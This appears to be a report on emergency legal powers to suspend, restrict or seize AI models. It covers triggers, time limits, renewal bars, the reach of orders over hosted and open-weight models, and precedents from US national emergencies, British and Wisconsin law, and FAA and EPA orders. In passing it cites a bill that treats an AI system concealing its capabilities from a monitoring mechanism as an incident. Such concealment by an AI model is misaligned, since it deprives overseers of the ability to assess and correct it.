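# Emergency powers for AI regulators: triggers, time limits, suspension, seizure and moratoria

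## What an emergency power over AI is, and the choices a law must make

An emergency power over AI is a legal authority to stop or restrict an AI system immediately, before the usual hearings and rulemaking, because waiting could allow grave harm. Officials use the power by issuing an emergency order, which binds a company as soon as it receives the order. State and city agencies in the United States have long had such powers over the businesses they license, but applying them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, is new.

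Interest in emergency powers over AI grew quickly in 2026. In June the US government took two models made by the AI company Anthropic offline, and members of Congress then introduced bills to create purpose-built powers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll, taken after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused. Klaassen and Frazier worry that nobody has made clear who would use the proposed "kill switches", what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified.

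### How regulation ordinarily stops a product

Ordinary regulation is deliberately slow. An agency that suspects a product is dangerous writes to the company with the facts and gives it time to answer or fix the fault. If that fails, the agency holds a hearing where both sides present evidence, and an official issues a written decision. The company can then appeal, usually to a court. The product often stays on the market for most of this time.

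Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency may suspend a licence only after giving the holder written notice and a chance to comply. The Act makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and emergency powers fall under the second exception.

Most emergency powers postpone the hearing but keep the rest of the procedure. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Action* (1997), an agency that finds an "immediate serious danger" to the public suspends or restricts the licence immediately and must start formal proceedings within 20 days. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Summary suspension* lets the mayor suspend certain licences without a prior hearing when a violation presents an "imminent danger", but requires written notice as soon as possible. Lawyers call the later hearing a post-deprivation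 hearing because it takes place after the company has already lost something. How long a government may delay that hearing is a question of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

### Six choices

Anyone drafting such a power has to settle six things: the trigger, the decision-maker, the permitted measures, the duration, the renewal and the review.

The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power. With a declared-emergency trigger, a head of government declares an emergency, which activates powers that may reach a whole sector. With an agency-determined trigger, a regulator or minister makes a finding about a particular product, firm or risk. The choice of decision-maker is partly separate, because a law can assign the same finding to a president, a cabinet minister, a technical agency or a judge. These decision-makers will differ in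 speed, expertise and exposure to political pressure.

Time limits come in two kinds. A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone extends it. A renewal bar stops officials from repeating an expired order on the same facts or without the legislature's approval. A sunset clause without a renewal bar may achieve little, since an official can reissue the same order as soon as it expires. Rules on review set who hears a challenge, how soon, and whether the order stays in force in the meantime.

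The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses each of these choices. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90. The Secretary may renew a final order any number of times, but must make a new finding each time. A company can ask for a quick hearing within the department and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

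The choices have to be judged together. A loose trigger is tolerable if the order expires within days and a judge reviews it quickly. But if the order has no end date, the same trigger gives one official something close to a licensing power over the industry.

### Weights, hosted models and open models

The effect an order can have depends on where the model is. Training an AI model produces its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as parameters representing the strength of connections in a neural network. The weights are stored as very large files of numbers. Anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model, and the files can be copied like any others.

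A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. Users send requests to those computers and receive answers, but the weights never leave, so every use passes through a system the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and people run the model on their own machines without the developer's further involvement.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, and it had no way to reverse that release. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face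 can delete the files they host, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or already has one.

### The range of measures

The table lists the measures from mildest to strongest. The order is approximate because a cease-and-desist order, for example, can be trivial or ruinous depending on what it forbids.

| Measure | Model hosted on a company's computers | Model whose weights are public |
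|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | The company adds filters or retrains the model, and every user gets the change at once | The developer can publish a safer version; old copies stay as they were |
| Limits on some users or functions | The servers refuse certain accounts, or switch off a function such as web browsing | No effect on private copies; works only at companies that host the model for others |
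| Throttling | The servers cap requests per hour, or the company gives the model fewer chips | Each holder runs the model as fast as their own hardware allows |
| Cease-and-desist order | A named company stops a specified act, such as letting customers retrain the model | The developer stops the act; strangers with copies are not parties to the order |
| Suspension | The servers stop answering or training stops for a time; the weights stay in storage | The developer stops its own work and service; downloaded copies keep running |
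| Recall | The company withdraws the model from the market and retrieves copies from partners | Hosting sites delete the files; existing copies survive |
| Seizure of weights | The government takes custody or control of the files, backups included | The government obtains what thousands of others still have |
| General moratorium | Every company stops the banned activity, whether training or deployment | New releases stop; use of existing copies is hard to detect |

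Much of the left-hand column comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which sets out tools for companies to use on their own models. The strongest are taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, and banning its redeployment until an independent reviewer approves. A second House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a similar set of escalating measures, including a return to an earlier version of the system. It would also require a company under an order to preserve the weights. That seems wise, since deleting them destroys evidence and cannot be undone if the alarm was false.

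The mild measures are harder to apply than they look. Throttling slows a harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, but does little when a single answer is enough to cause harm. Limiting a model to certain users requires knowing who the users are. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, yet it became a worldwide shutdown. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that this happened because Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that officials should have tried something narrower, such as putting extra safeguards on the one dangerous behaviour. It notes that one of the models later came back for roughly 100 vetted US institutions, which shows that a narrower remedy was workable, though not that anyone could have set it up on the first day.

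Some tools control the credentials or chips an AI system needs, rather than the model itself. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product for stopping AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Such chips could in principle stop even a downloaded model, but only on machines that contain them.

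Without something of that kind, an order about a model whose weights are public reaches few beyond the developer and the larger hosting companies. O'Brien and colleagues call their own restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers must set the safety margin differently for such models, since most controls on deployment disappear once the weights are released. An emergency power is therefore most useful before publication, which is a reason to let it cover development and internal use as well as sale. Theft could put a hosted model in the same position, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

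### Acting wrongly and acting too late

An official with an emergency power can err by shutting down a model that would have done no harm, or by waiting for better evidence while a model causes harm.

ControlAI, a campaign group, warns about delay. If one developer notices a serious problem in another's system, it could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues are more concerned about the harm a shutdown can do. It breaks whatever customers have built on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies have used for a year could do much more harm.

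Judges face the same dilemma when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced it to a formula: multiply the harm of each mistake by its probability, and choose the smaller product. Adapted to AI, let *p* be the probability that the model, if left running, causes the harm before an ordinary proceeding could finish. Let *H* be the harm an order would prevent, and *C* the cost of an order that proves unnecessary. The official should act if

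*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as requiring *p* to exceed *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would prevent $18 billion of harm if the danger is real and would waste $2 billion if it is not. The threshold is 2/20, or 10%. At a probability of 15%, waiting has an expected cost of $2.7 billion and acting $1.7 billion, so the official should act. At 5% the figures are $0.9 billion and $1.9 billion, and the official should wait. Changing the stakes moves the threshold a long way:

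| Case | Harm prevented (*H*) | Cost if unnecessary (*C*) | Evidence needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $18 billion | $2 billion | 10% |
| Same shutdown, much larger harm | $198 billion | $2 billion | 1% |
| Shutdown of a model that more people depend on | $18 billion | $6 billion | 25% |
| Switching off one function, which prevents half the harm | $9 billion | $0.1 billion | about 1% |

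The last row gives the best argument for writing mild measures into a law. At a probability of 5%, the official in the example cannot justify a full shutdown but can easily justify switching off the function. *H* is only the harm the order would prevent, which may be a small part of the harm the model could do if its weights are public.

Posner did not offer the formula as a new legal standard, and he conceded that the quantities in it usually cannot be measured. The difficulty is worse with AI. If the possible harm is $2 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and nobody can tell good evidence from a rumour at that level. A drafter can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting how long the first order lasts. A three-day shutdown costs far less than a three-month one, so it makes sense to allow a short order on thin evidence and require more evidence to extend it. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly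 this approach, requiring only a preliminary determination for the provisional order but a full written finding for the final order.

### What "imminent" can mean

Many emergency laws require the danger to be "imminent" or "immediate", and for AI the word has at least three possible meanings.

The strictest trigger requires that harm has already begun. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close, because the government may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". But the bill counts some events that injure nobody as incidents, such as a system concealing what it can do from a monitoring mechanism. Waiting for an incident makes a false alarm less likely, but it works poorly against harm that happens all at once.

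The word can also mean harm expected within days, as when investigators learn that a criminal group is using a model to prepare an attack for next week. Most people probably understand it this way.

Under the loosest meaning, it is enough that the model could cause grave harm at any time, even if nobody knows when or whether it will. The June 2026 order seems to fit this meaning. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the order apparently rested on a tip that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions.

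In the formula, *p* is the chance of disaster during only the time an ordinary proceeding would take. Suppose the proceeding takes 60 days and a dangerous capability has a 10% chance of leading to disaster in any given year. Then *p* is about 1.7%. That is well below the 10% needed to justify the first shutdown in the table, but it is enough to justify the shutdown with the much larger potential harm, or switching off the single function. A dangerous capability alone can therefore justify an emergency order if the potential harm is enormous or the measure costs little. Otherwise, the regulator has time to hold the hearing first.

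A statute's wording may not distinguish between these meanings. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or very large losses. Read literally, this requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore find an imminent catastrophic risk in a model that has hurt nobody and that nobody is known to be planning to misuse.

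## Emergencies declared by a president or government, and why expiry dates often fail

Many governments have laws that let them take on extra powers by declaring an emergency. These laws weren't written for AI, but a president or prime minister faced with a dangerous model might well turn to them first because they already exist. Unlike the AI bills of 2026, they also have a track record. Expiry dates have worked poorly in the fifty years of the US National Emergencies Act of 1976.

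### Declaring and renewing an emergency in the United States

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Together they gave the president about 470 special powers. Congress wanted future presidents to declare emergencies openly and to justify keeping them.

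To declare an emergency, the president signs a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the statutes he or she intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency or require anyone else to agree that one exists.

A declaration works only by unlocking powers that Congress has placed in other laws. Some of these cover minor subjects, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions rules about disposing of garbage at sea. Researchers at the Brennan Center have listed about 150 such powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, and presidents have never used many of them. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 that carry no meaningful condition beyond the president's declaration.

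Every US national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the preceding 90 days, publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. The president doesn't have to provide new evidence. President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the embassy hostages in January 1981, but the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency into its 48th year on the grounds that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

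Other renewals are just as routine. In September 2026 President Trump continued the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row according to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026). In December the White House extended an emergency over the drug trade in a notice that reported a 14% fall in overdose deaths, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

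The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Leaving out orders that only extend another declaration, 47 were in force on that date:

| Period of declaration | Emergencies in force, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 |
| 1990s | 5 |
| 2000s | 9 |
| 2010s | 15 |
| 2020 to June 2026 | 17 |

Their median age was 11 years, and twelve were more than 20 years old.

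Some emergencies do expire. The Brennan Center found no notice ending or continuing the 2009 swine flu emergency or a 2020 emergency over critical minerals. Presidents seem to have lost interest in them. When a president wants to keep an emergency, even a missed deadline may not matter. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice continuing it came late, and then carried on as before.

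The Act also lets a president declare an emergency again after it has ended. Trump declared one at the southern border in 2019, President Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump declared it again in 2025. Nobody renewed the emergency Trump declared in 2020 over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, but the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) started a new one on the same subject in August.

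### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 Act relied on Congress to end emergencies that had gone on too long. A simple majority in each chamber could end one by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had overruled the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Its reasoning covered every "legislative veto" of this kind, including the one in the 1976 Act.

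Congress responded in 1985 by replacing the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. In March 2019, both chambers voted to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short. Congress has ended one of the 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, the COVID-19 emergency, which ended in April 2023 because Biden signed the resolution.

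The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Nothing happens if they don't, and neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019. Any member can introduce a resolution to end one, which the committee then has 15 calendar days to report, but the House can suspend that deadline. In March 2025, its majority adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against Trump's February tariff emergencies.

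Courts have done little to fill the gap. Judges often treat whether an emergency exists as a "political question" that is not theirs to decide. They are more willing to review whether a particular measure falls within the power the president has invoked. Diamond argues that courts should also use evidentiary hearings and internal documents to examine whether the stated emergency is genuine. Diamond cites the national energy emergency of 2025, which the administration declared over insufficient supply while it was blocking wind projects.

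### Foreign threats and foreign property

Nearly all the emergencies in force rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Typically, the Treasury freezes a foreign official's assets and forbids Americans to do business with that official.

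The president's powers under IEEPA exclude personal communications and "information or informational materials". Congress added the exemption for information in 1988 so that sanctions would not stop books, films and news from crossing borders. The exemption also protected software, at least for a while. In 2020 Trump used an existing emergency to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos that users shared were probably informational materials.

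The Supreme Court set another limit in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the act's power to "regulate" importation. Six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant". It did not change the powers to block and prohibit, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* notes that it did not settle whether a president may use IEEPA for quotas or embargoes.

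Part of the ruling could still help an AI company. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts will not read a statute as granting a power of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly says so. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so this part does not bind lower courts. The argument would probably be more useful against an attempt to license the whole industry through IEEPA than against an order blocking one model's sale to one country.

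The tariff cases also show how slow court review can be. The plaintiffs won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court's decision. By then, the first tariffs on Canadian goods had lasted almost a year. An AI developer forced offline for that long might lose most of its customers even if it won its case.

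### How far these powers reach a domestic AI developer

In *Learning Resources*, the Court described IEEPA's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A US developer that sells access to its model abroad fits the second half of that description. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, think a president could use IEEPA to build a partial licensing system, for example by requiring American companies to put a model through safety evaluations before selling subscriptions to foreigners.

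The president might not need a new declaration. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks has been in force since 2015, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it. Under that order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who might be training powerful models.

It is unsettled whether the informational-materials exemption protects a model. Model weights fit it poorly, since people cannot read them and they serve to make a computer do something. A chatbot's answers to a user in another country look much more like a publication. A court could therefore allow a ban on exporting the weights but reject a ban on answering questions. With a hosted model, however, the company sells the answers, so a ban on exporting the weights would not stop those sales.

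IEEPA is less useful when the danger is domestic. Suppose a model starts behaving dangerously in a data centre in California before its developer has released it. The threat does not come from abroad, and there may be no foreign interest in the property. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign investors, because in *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002) a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets on the grounds that foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. But extending that reasoning to a technology company's minority shareholders would be a considerable step, and the president would still lack a foreign threat.

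IEEPA's foreign limit may matter less once a company has released a hosted model, because a company that cannot tell foreign users from American ones may have to shut out both, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A president could therefore use IEEPA to take a commercial service offline worldwide, yet be unable to use it to stop the same company from training a more dangerous successor.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is not limited to cases with a foreign connection. After proclaiming a national emergency, the president may close or take over any device that emits radio waves within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress had radio stations in mind, but the wording now covers most laptops, though Bullock and colleagues note that it may not cover servers connected by optical fibre. They think the section is unlikely to be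 used for AI because there is no precedent and a court might well reject that reading. The 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would instead give the president an emergency power written specifically for AI.

### Britain and Wisconsin

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers for a much shorter time. The government may make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and if the need is urgent and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The danger may be only "about to occur". The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or confiscating property, but they must be proportionate. Ministers could almost certainly use them to shut down a data centre if the threat from the model inside it met these conditions.

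Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The Act expressly allows ministers to make new ones, which also need approval. In theory, ministers who lost the vote could issue new regulations the next day. The House of Commons could respond by removing the government, which the US Congress cannot do.

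No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the pandemic, so the best evidence comes from the law it replaced. The Emergency Powers Act 1920 also required a fresh proclamation every month and parliamentary approval of the regulations. During the general strike and coal dispute of 1926, the government renewed the emergency every month for most of the year. A government with a reliable majority can usually get its extension, but it has to defend the emergency in public each time, which publishing a notice in the Federal Register does not require.

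Wisconsin's law is stricter, although only a lawsuit established that. A governor may declare a state of emergency for up to 60 days, and only the legislature may extend it. Governor Tony Evers declared one over COVID-19 in March 2020, and it expired in May without an extension. He declared another in July and more in September, November and January 2021. The legislature revoked the January emergency on 4 February, and Evers declared a new one the same day.

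In *Fabick v. Evers* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled four to three against the governor. The majority reasoned that the law ties each emergency to a particular cause, so once 60 days have passed or the legislature has revoked the emergency, the governor may not declare another for the same cause. Otherwise governors would never need to ask the legislature for an extension, and its power to grant one would be pointless.

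| Law | First period | Who can prolong it | Can the same official start again on the same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | One year | The president, by notice | Yes |
| Civil Contingencies Act | 30 days, or less if Parliament does not approve | Ministers, by making new regulations | Yes, but each set needs Parliament's approval |
| Wisconsin's emergency law after *Fabick* | 60 days | The legislature | No |

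The majority's reasoning applies to any emergency power over AI. Even a much shorter time limit does not help much without a bar on renewal. A minister who must sign a new suspension every 30 days can keep a model offline for two years by signing 24 or 25 times. With a bar on renewal, the minister has to persuade someone else, who may ask whether the danger is still there.

### When the facts are "the same"

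A bar on renewing emergencies needs a test for whether a new declaration covers the same emergency, and *Fabick* shows how hard that test is to write. Evers argued that each declaration answered a new situation, such as students returning to campuses or a sharp rise in cases. The majority thought the cause was COVID-19 throughout. The dissenters thought that a much worse outbreak was a new emergency and that nothing in the statute forbade a new declaration. Both positions are reasonable, because the same virus may pose a different problem when it spreads faster.

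AI will produce more disputes over what counts as "the same facts" because the product keeps changing. Suppose a regulator suspends a model that can help people design a pathogen, and the order expires after 60 days. The developer relaunches the model under a new version number, and a month later police find a group using it to plan an attack. If "the same facts" means the same type of danger, the bar on repeat orders blocks a second suspension even after the police discovery. If any change in circumstances counts as new facts, the new version number is enough to justify a second order, and an official who wants to keep the model suspended could cite a similar change every 60 days.

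It seems better to tie the bar to evidence, so that the regulator could issue a second order only on significant evidence that it did not have, and could not reasonably have obtained, when it issued the first. This would allow a second order based on the discovery of the plot but not one based on the new version number. A judge would have to decide whether the evidence met the test, and the government should carry the burden of proof, since it knows what evidence it had. The test would also discourage officials from holding evidence back to justify a later order.

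Even a well-drafted bar can end an order too early. A dangerous capability does not disappear after 60 days, and the regulator may have no new evidence because the original evidence was conclusive. The law therefore needs a way to extend the order on the same facts, either through the legislature or through an ordinary hearing that the regulator starts on the first day. Wisconsin's legislature had the power to extend Evers's emergency and chose not to. A drawback of this design is that legislators may sometimes choose badly.

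### Proposals to make Congress vote

The Brennan Center proposes that a national emergency declaration in the United States should end after about 30 days unless Congress approves it, and that every later renewal should need approval too. Several bills would do this, including the ARTICLE ONE Act, which senators first introduced in 2019. Supporters of an emergency would need a majority in both chambers to keep it, whereas opponents now need 67 senators and 290 representatives to end it over a veto. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the ARTICLE ONE Act would also bar the president from declaring another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term, although the bill does not define that phrase.

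The 2019 bill might have a modest effect. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), though presidents might declare fewer emergencies or end them sooner.

The case for presidential flexibility is stronger for foreign sanctions than for most other subjects. Sanctions work partly by convincing a foreign government that it cannot wait them out. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, and described frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip" for the president. Frozen assets give the president less leverage if the freeze might lapse because the Senate ran out of time. Renewing 47 emergencies separately would take 94 floor votes a year, and a few determined members could hold up any of them to win concessions on something else.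 *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, published by the government watchdog group POGO, would nonetheless put existing emergencies through the same renewal process. The Brennan Center would deal with IEEPA separately, because it doubts that approval votes alone would fix that law's problems.

The argument from speed is weaker because the proposals leave the first 30 days to the president. Presidents can act overnight and see classified intelligence, which matters a great deal on the first day of an AI emergency. Within 30 days, though, Congress can receive a classified briefing and debate the evidence. A president who still cannot win a majority in both chambers may not have a strong case, unless Congress is too divided to act on a danger that most of its members accept.

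Members of both parties support reform, but the Cato Institute observes that each party loses interest in limiting presidential power when it holds the White House. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces the president's emergency powers. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

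## Emergency orders by safety agencies, and what due process requires of them

A safety agency's emergency order is usually much narrower than a president's declared emergency. An official makes a finding about one aircraft type, mine or chemical, and the order applies only to that. US agencies have had such powers over aviation, pesticides, mining, medicines and securities for decades, and companies have challenged several of them in court. Those cases help show how fast a regulator can act on its own finding and how soon it must then hear the other side.

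### Grounding aircraft and pilots

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order a whole aircraft type grounded without notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the Administrator need only be "of the opinion" that an emergency related to air safety requires immediate action. The Administrator must begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately, but has no deadline for ending the order.

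The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order on 13 March 2019. One 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October and another in Ethiopia three days before the order, killing 346 people in all. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), relied on wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the crashes. The acting administrator claimed only that the two crashes might share a cause, not that he knew what it was. Planes in the air could land but not take off again, and airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or for testing.

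The FAA was still defending the 737 MAX's safety as dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). President Trump then announced the U.S. grounding (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019). An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee released a year later, had estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix it.

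The grounding lasted 20 months. Operators had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the court had no deadline for ruling. In November 2020 the FAA replaced the order with an airworthiness directive, an ordinary safety rule. According to FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the directive required repairs before planes already in the US fleet could fly again. For those planes, FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) took effect only when the agency published the directive, so there was no gap between the order and the directive. An AI law could copy this by keeping a suspension in force until permanent conditions on the model replace it, though the suspension would still need an outer time limit.

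A pilot or airline that loses a certificate gets much faster review. The FAA can make the loss immediate by declaring an emergency, but the U.S. Code gives the holder 48 hours to challenge that declaration before a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Board must rule within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder keeps the certificate during the appeal, which the Board must decide within 60 days. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, hearings must finish within 30 days and typically last a day or two, and a holder who wants more time to prepare can waive the fast timetable.

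Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Before then, according to the NTSB's *Practice and procedures*, the FAA's emergency findings had no administrative review. The review decides only whether the order must take effect immediately, a much narrower question than whether the holder should lose the certificate. A reviewer could probably decide in a few days whether an order against an AI model must take effect immediately, even if testing how dangerous the model is would take months.

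### Suspending a pesticide

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can permanently cancel a pesticide's registration, but a contested cancellation takes a year or more. In the meantime, it can suspend the registration after a quicker hearing or, in an emergency, suspend it first and hold that hearing afterwards. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan compared emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a court issues while it decides whether to grant an injunction.

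An emergency suspension requires two findings. The pesticide must pose an "imminent hazard", meaning that its risks would probably outweigh its benefits during the time a cancellation takes. The danger must also be too urgent to wait for a suspension hearing. As in the formula adapted from Posner, the test considers harm likely to occur before the ordinary process can finish, so more dangers can qualify as emergencies when that process is slow. EPA assumed in 2024 that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months, so it could consider the harm likely over that whole period.

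The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* sets a tight timetable. A hearing must start within five days of the manufacturer's request. The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence closes to recommend a decision, and the head of EPA then has seven days to decide. The emergency order expires after 90 days unless EPA has started cancellation by then. The manufacturer can also sue immediately, but the order stays in force unless a judge pauses it.

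EPA used the power in August 2024 against DCPA, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli and onions. Its order (Federal Register, 2024) relied mainly on a study in which rat fetuses showed thyroid hormone changes at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. EPA estimated that some people applying the product were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams, and it feared permanent damage to the brains of children exposed in the womb.

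The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already promised to stop selling DCPA until EPA approved new safety instructions. EPA gave the promise little weight because the agency could not enforce it, AMVAC could resume sales at any time, and growers could still lawfully spray their existing stocks. A regulator would have the same doubts about an AI developer's voluntary pause, especially if partners already held copies of the model.

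This emergency developed slowly. EPA demanded the thyroid study in 2013, with a deadline of January 2016, and AMVAC delivered it in August 2022 (EPA, 2024). EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023 and issued the order 15 months later. AMVAC soon offered to give up its registrations, and EPA announced the final cancellation in October 2024, eleven weeks after the order (EPA, 2024).

The first emergency suspension, in February 1979, was based on weaker evidence. EPA stopped several uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T after a study linked spraying in an Oregon forest region to miscarriages. The study counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and its report warned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. EPA had no separate study of how a related weedkiller, Silvex, affected people, but suspended it too because it contained the same contaminant and users would probably switch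 to it.

Dow Chemical sued six days later. The judge heard four days of testimony and ruled 43 days after the orders. He thought some of Dow's criticisms raised serious doubts about the study, but he "reluctantly" left the suspension of 2,4,5-T in place because Dow had not shown that EPA's conclusions were completely without foundation. That standard is so deferential that a judge can uphold an order he or she would never have issued.

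### Mines, medicines and markets

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 gives federal inspectors less choice. An inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm, must order the mine to stop all or part of its work. A danger of death or serious injury meets the Act's test if a rational person would not stay exposed to the hazard for as long as it takes to fix. If the operator asks for temporary relief, the government must answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine.

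The health secretary may suspend a drug's approval if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", but may not delegate that decision to the Food and Drug Administration. Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug, in July 1977 after a consumer group petitioned him to. Phenformin could cause a build-up of acid in the blood that was often fatal. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep the drug sued and lost in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). This seems to be the only time a secretary has used the power.

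Califano allowed 90 days before general sales of the drug ended, even though it was an imminent hazard. Taking diabetics off it overnight would have been dangerous too. A hospital that depends on an AI model might also need time to switch, so a regulator could bar new customers at once and give existing ones longer.

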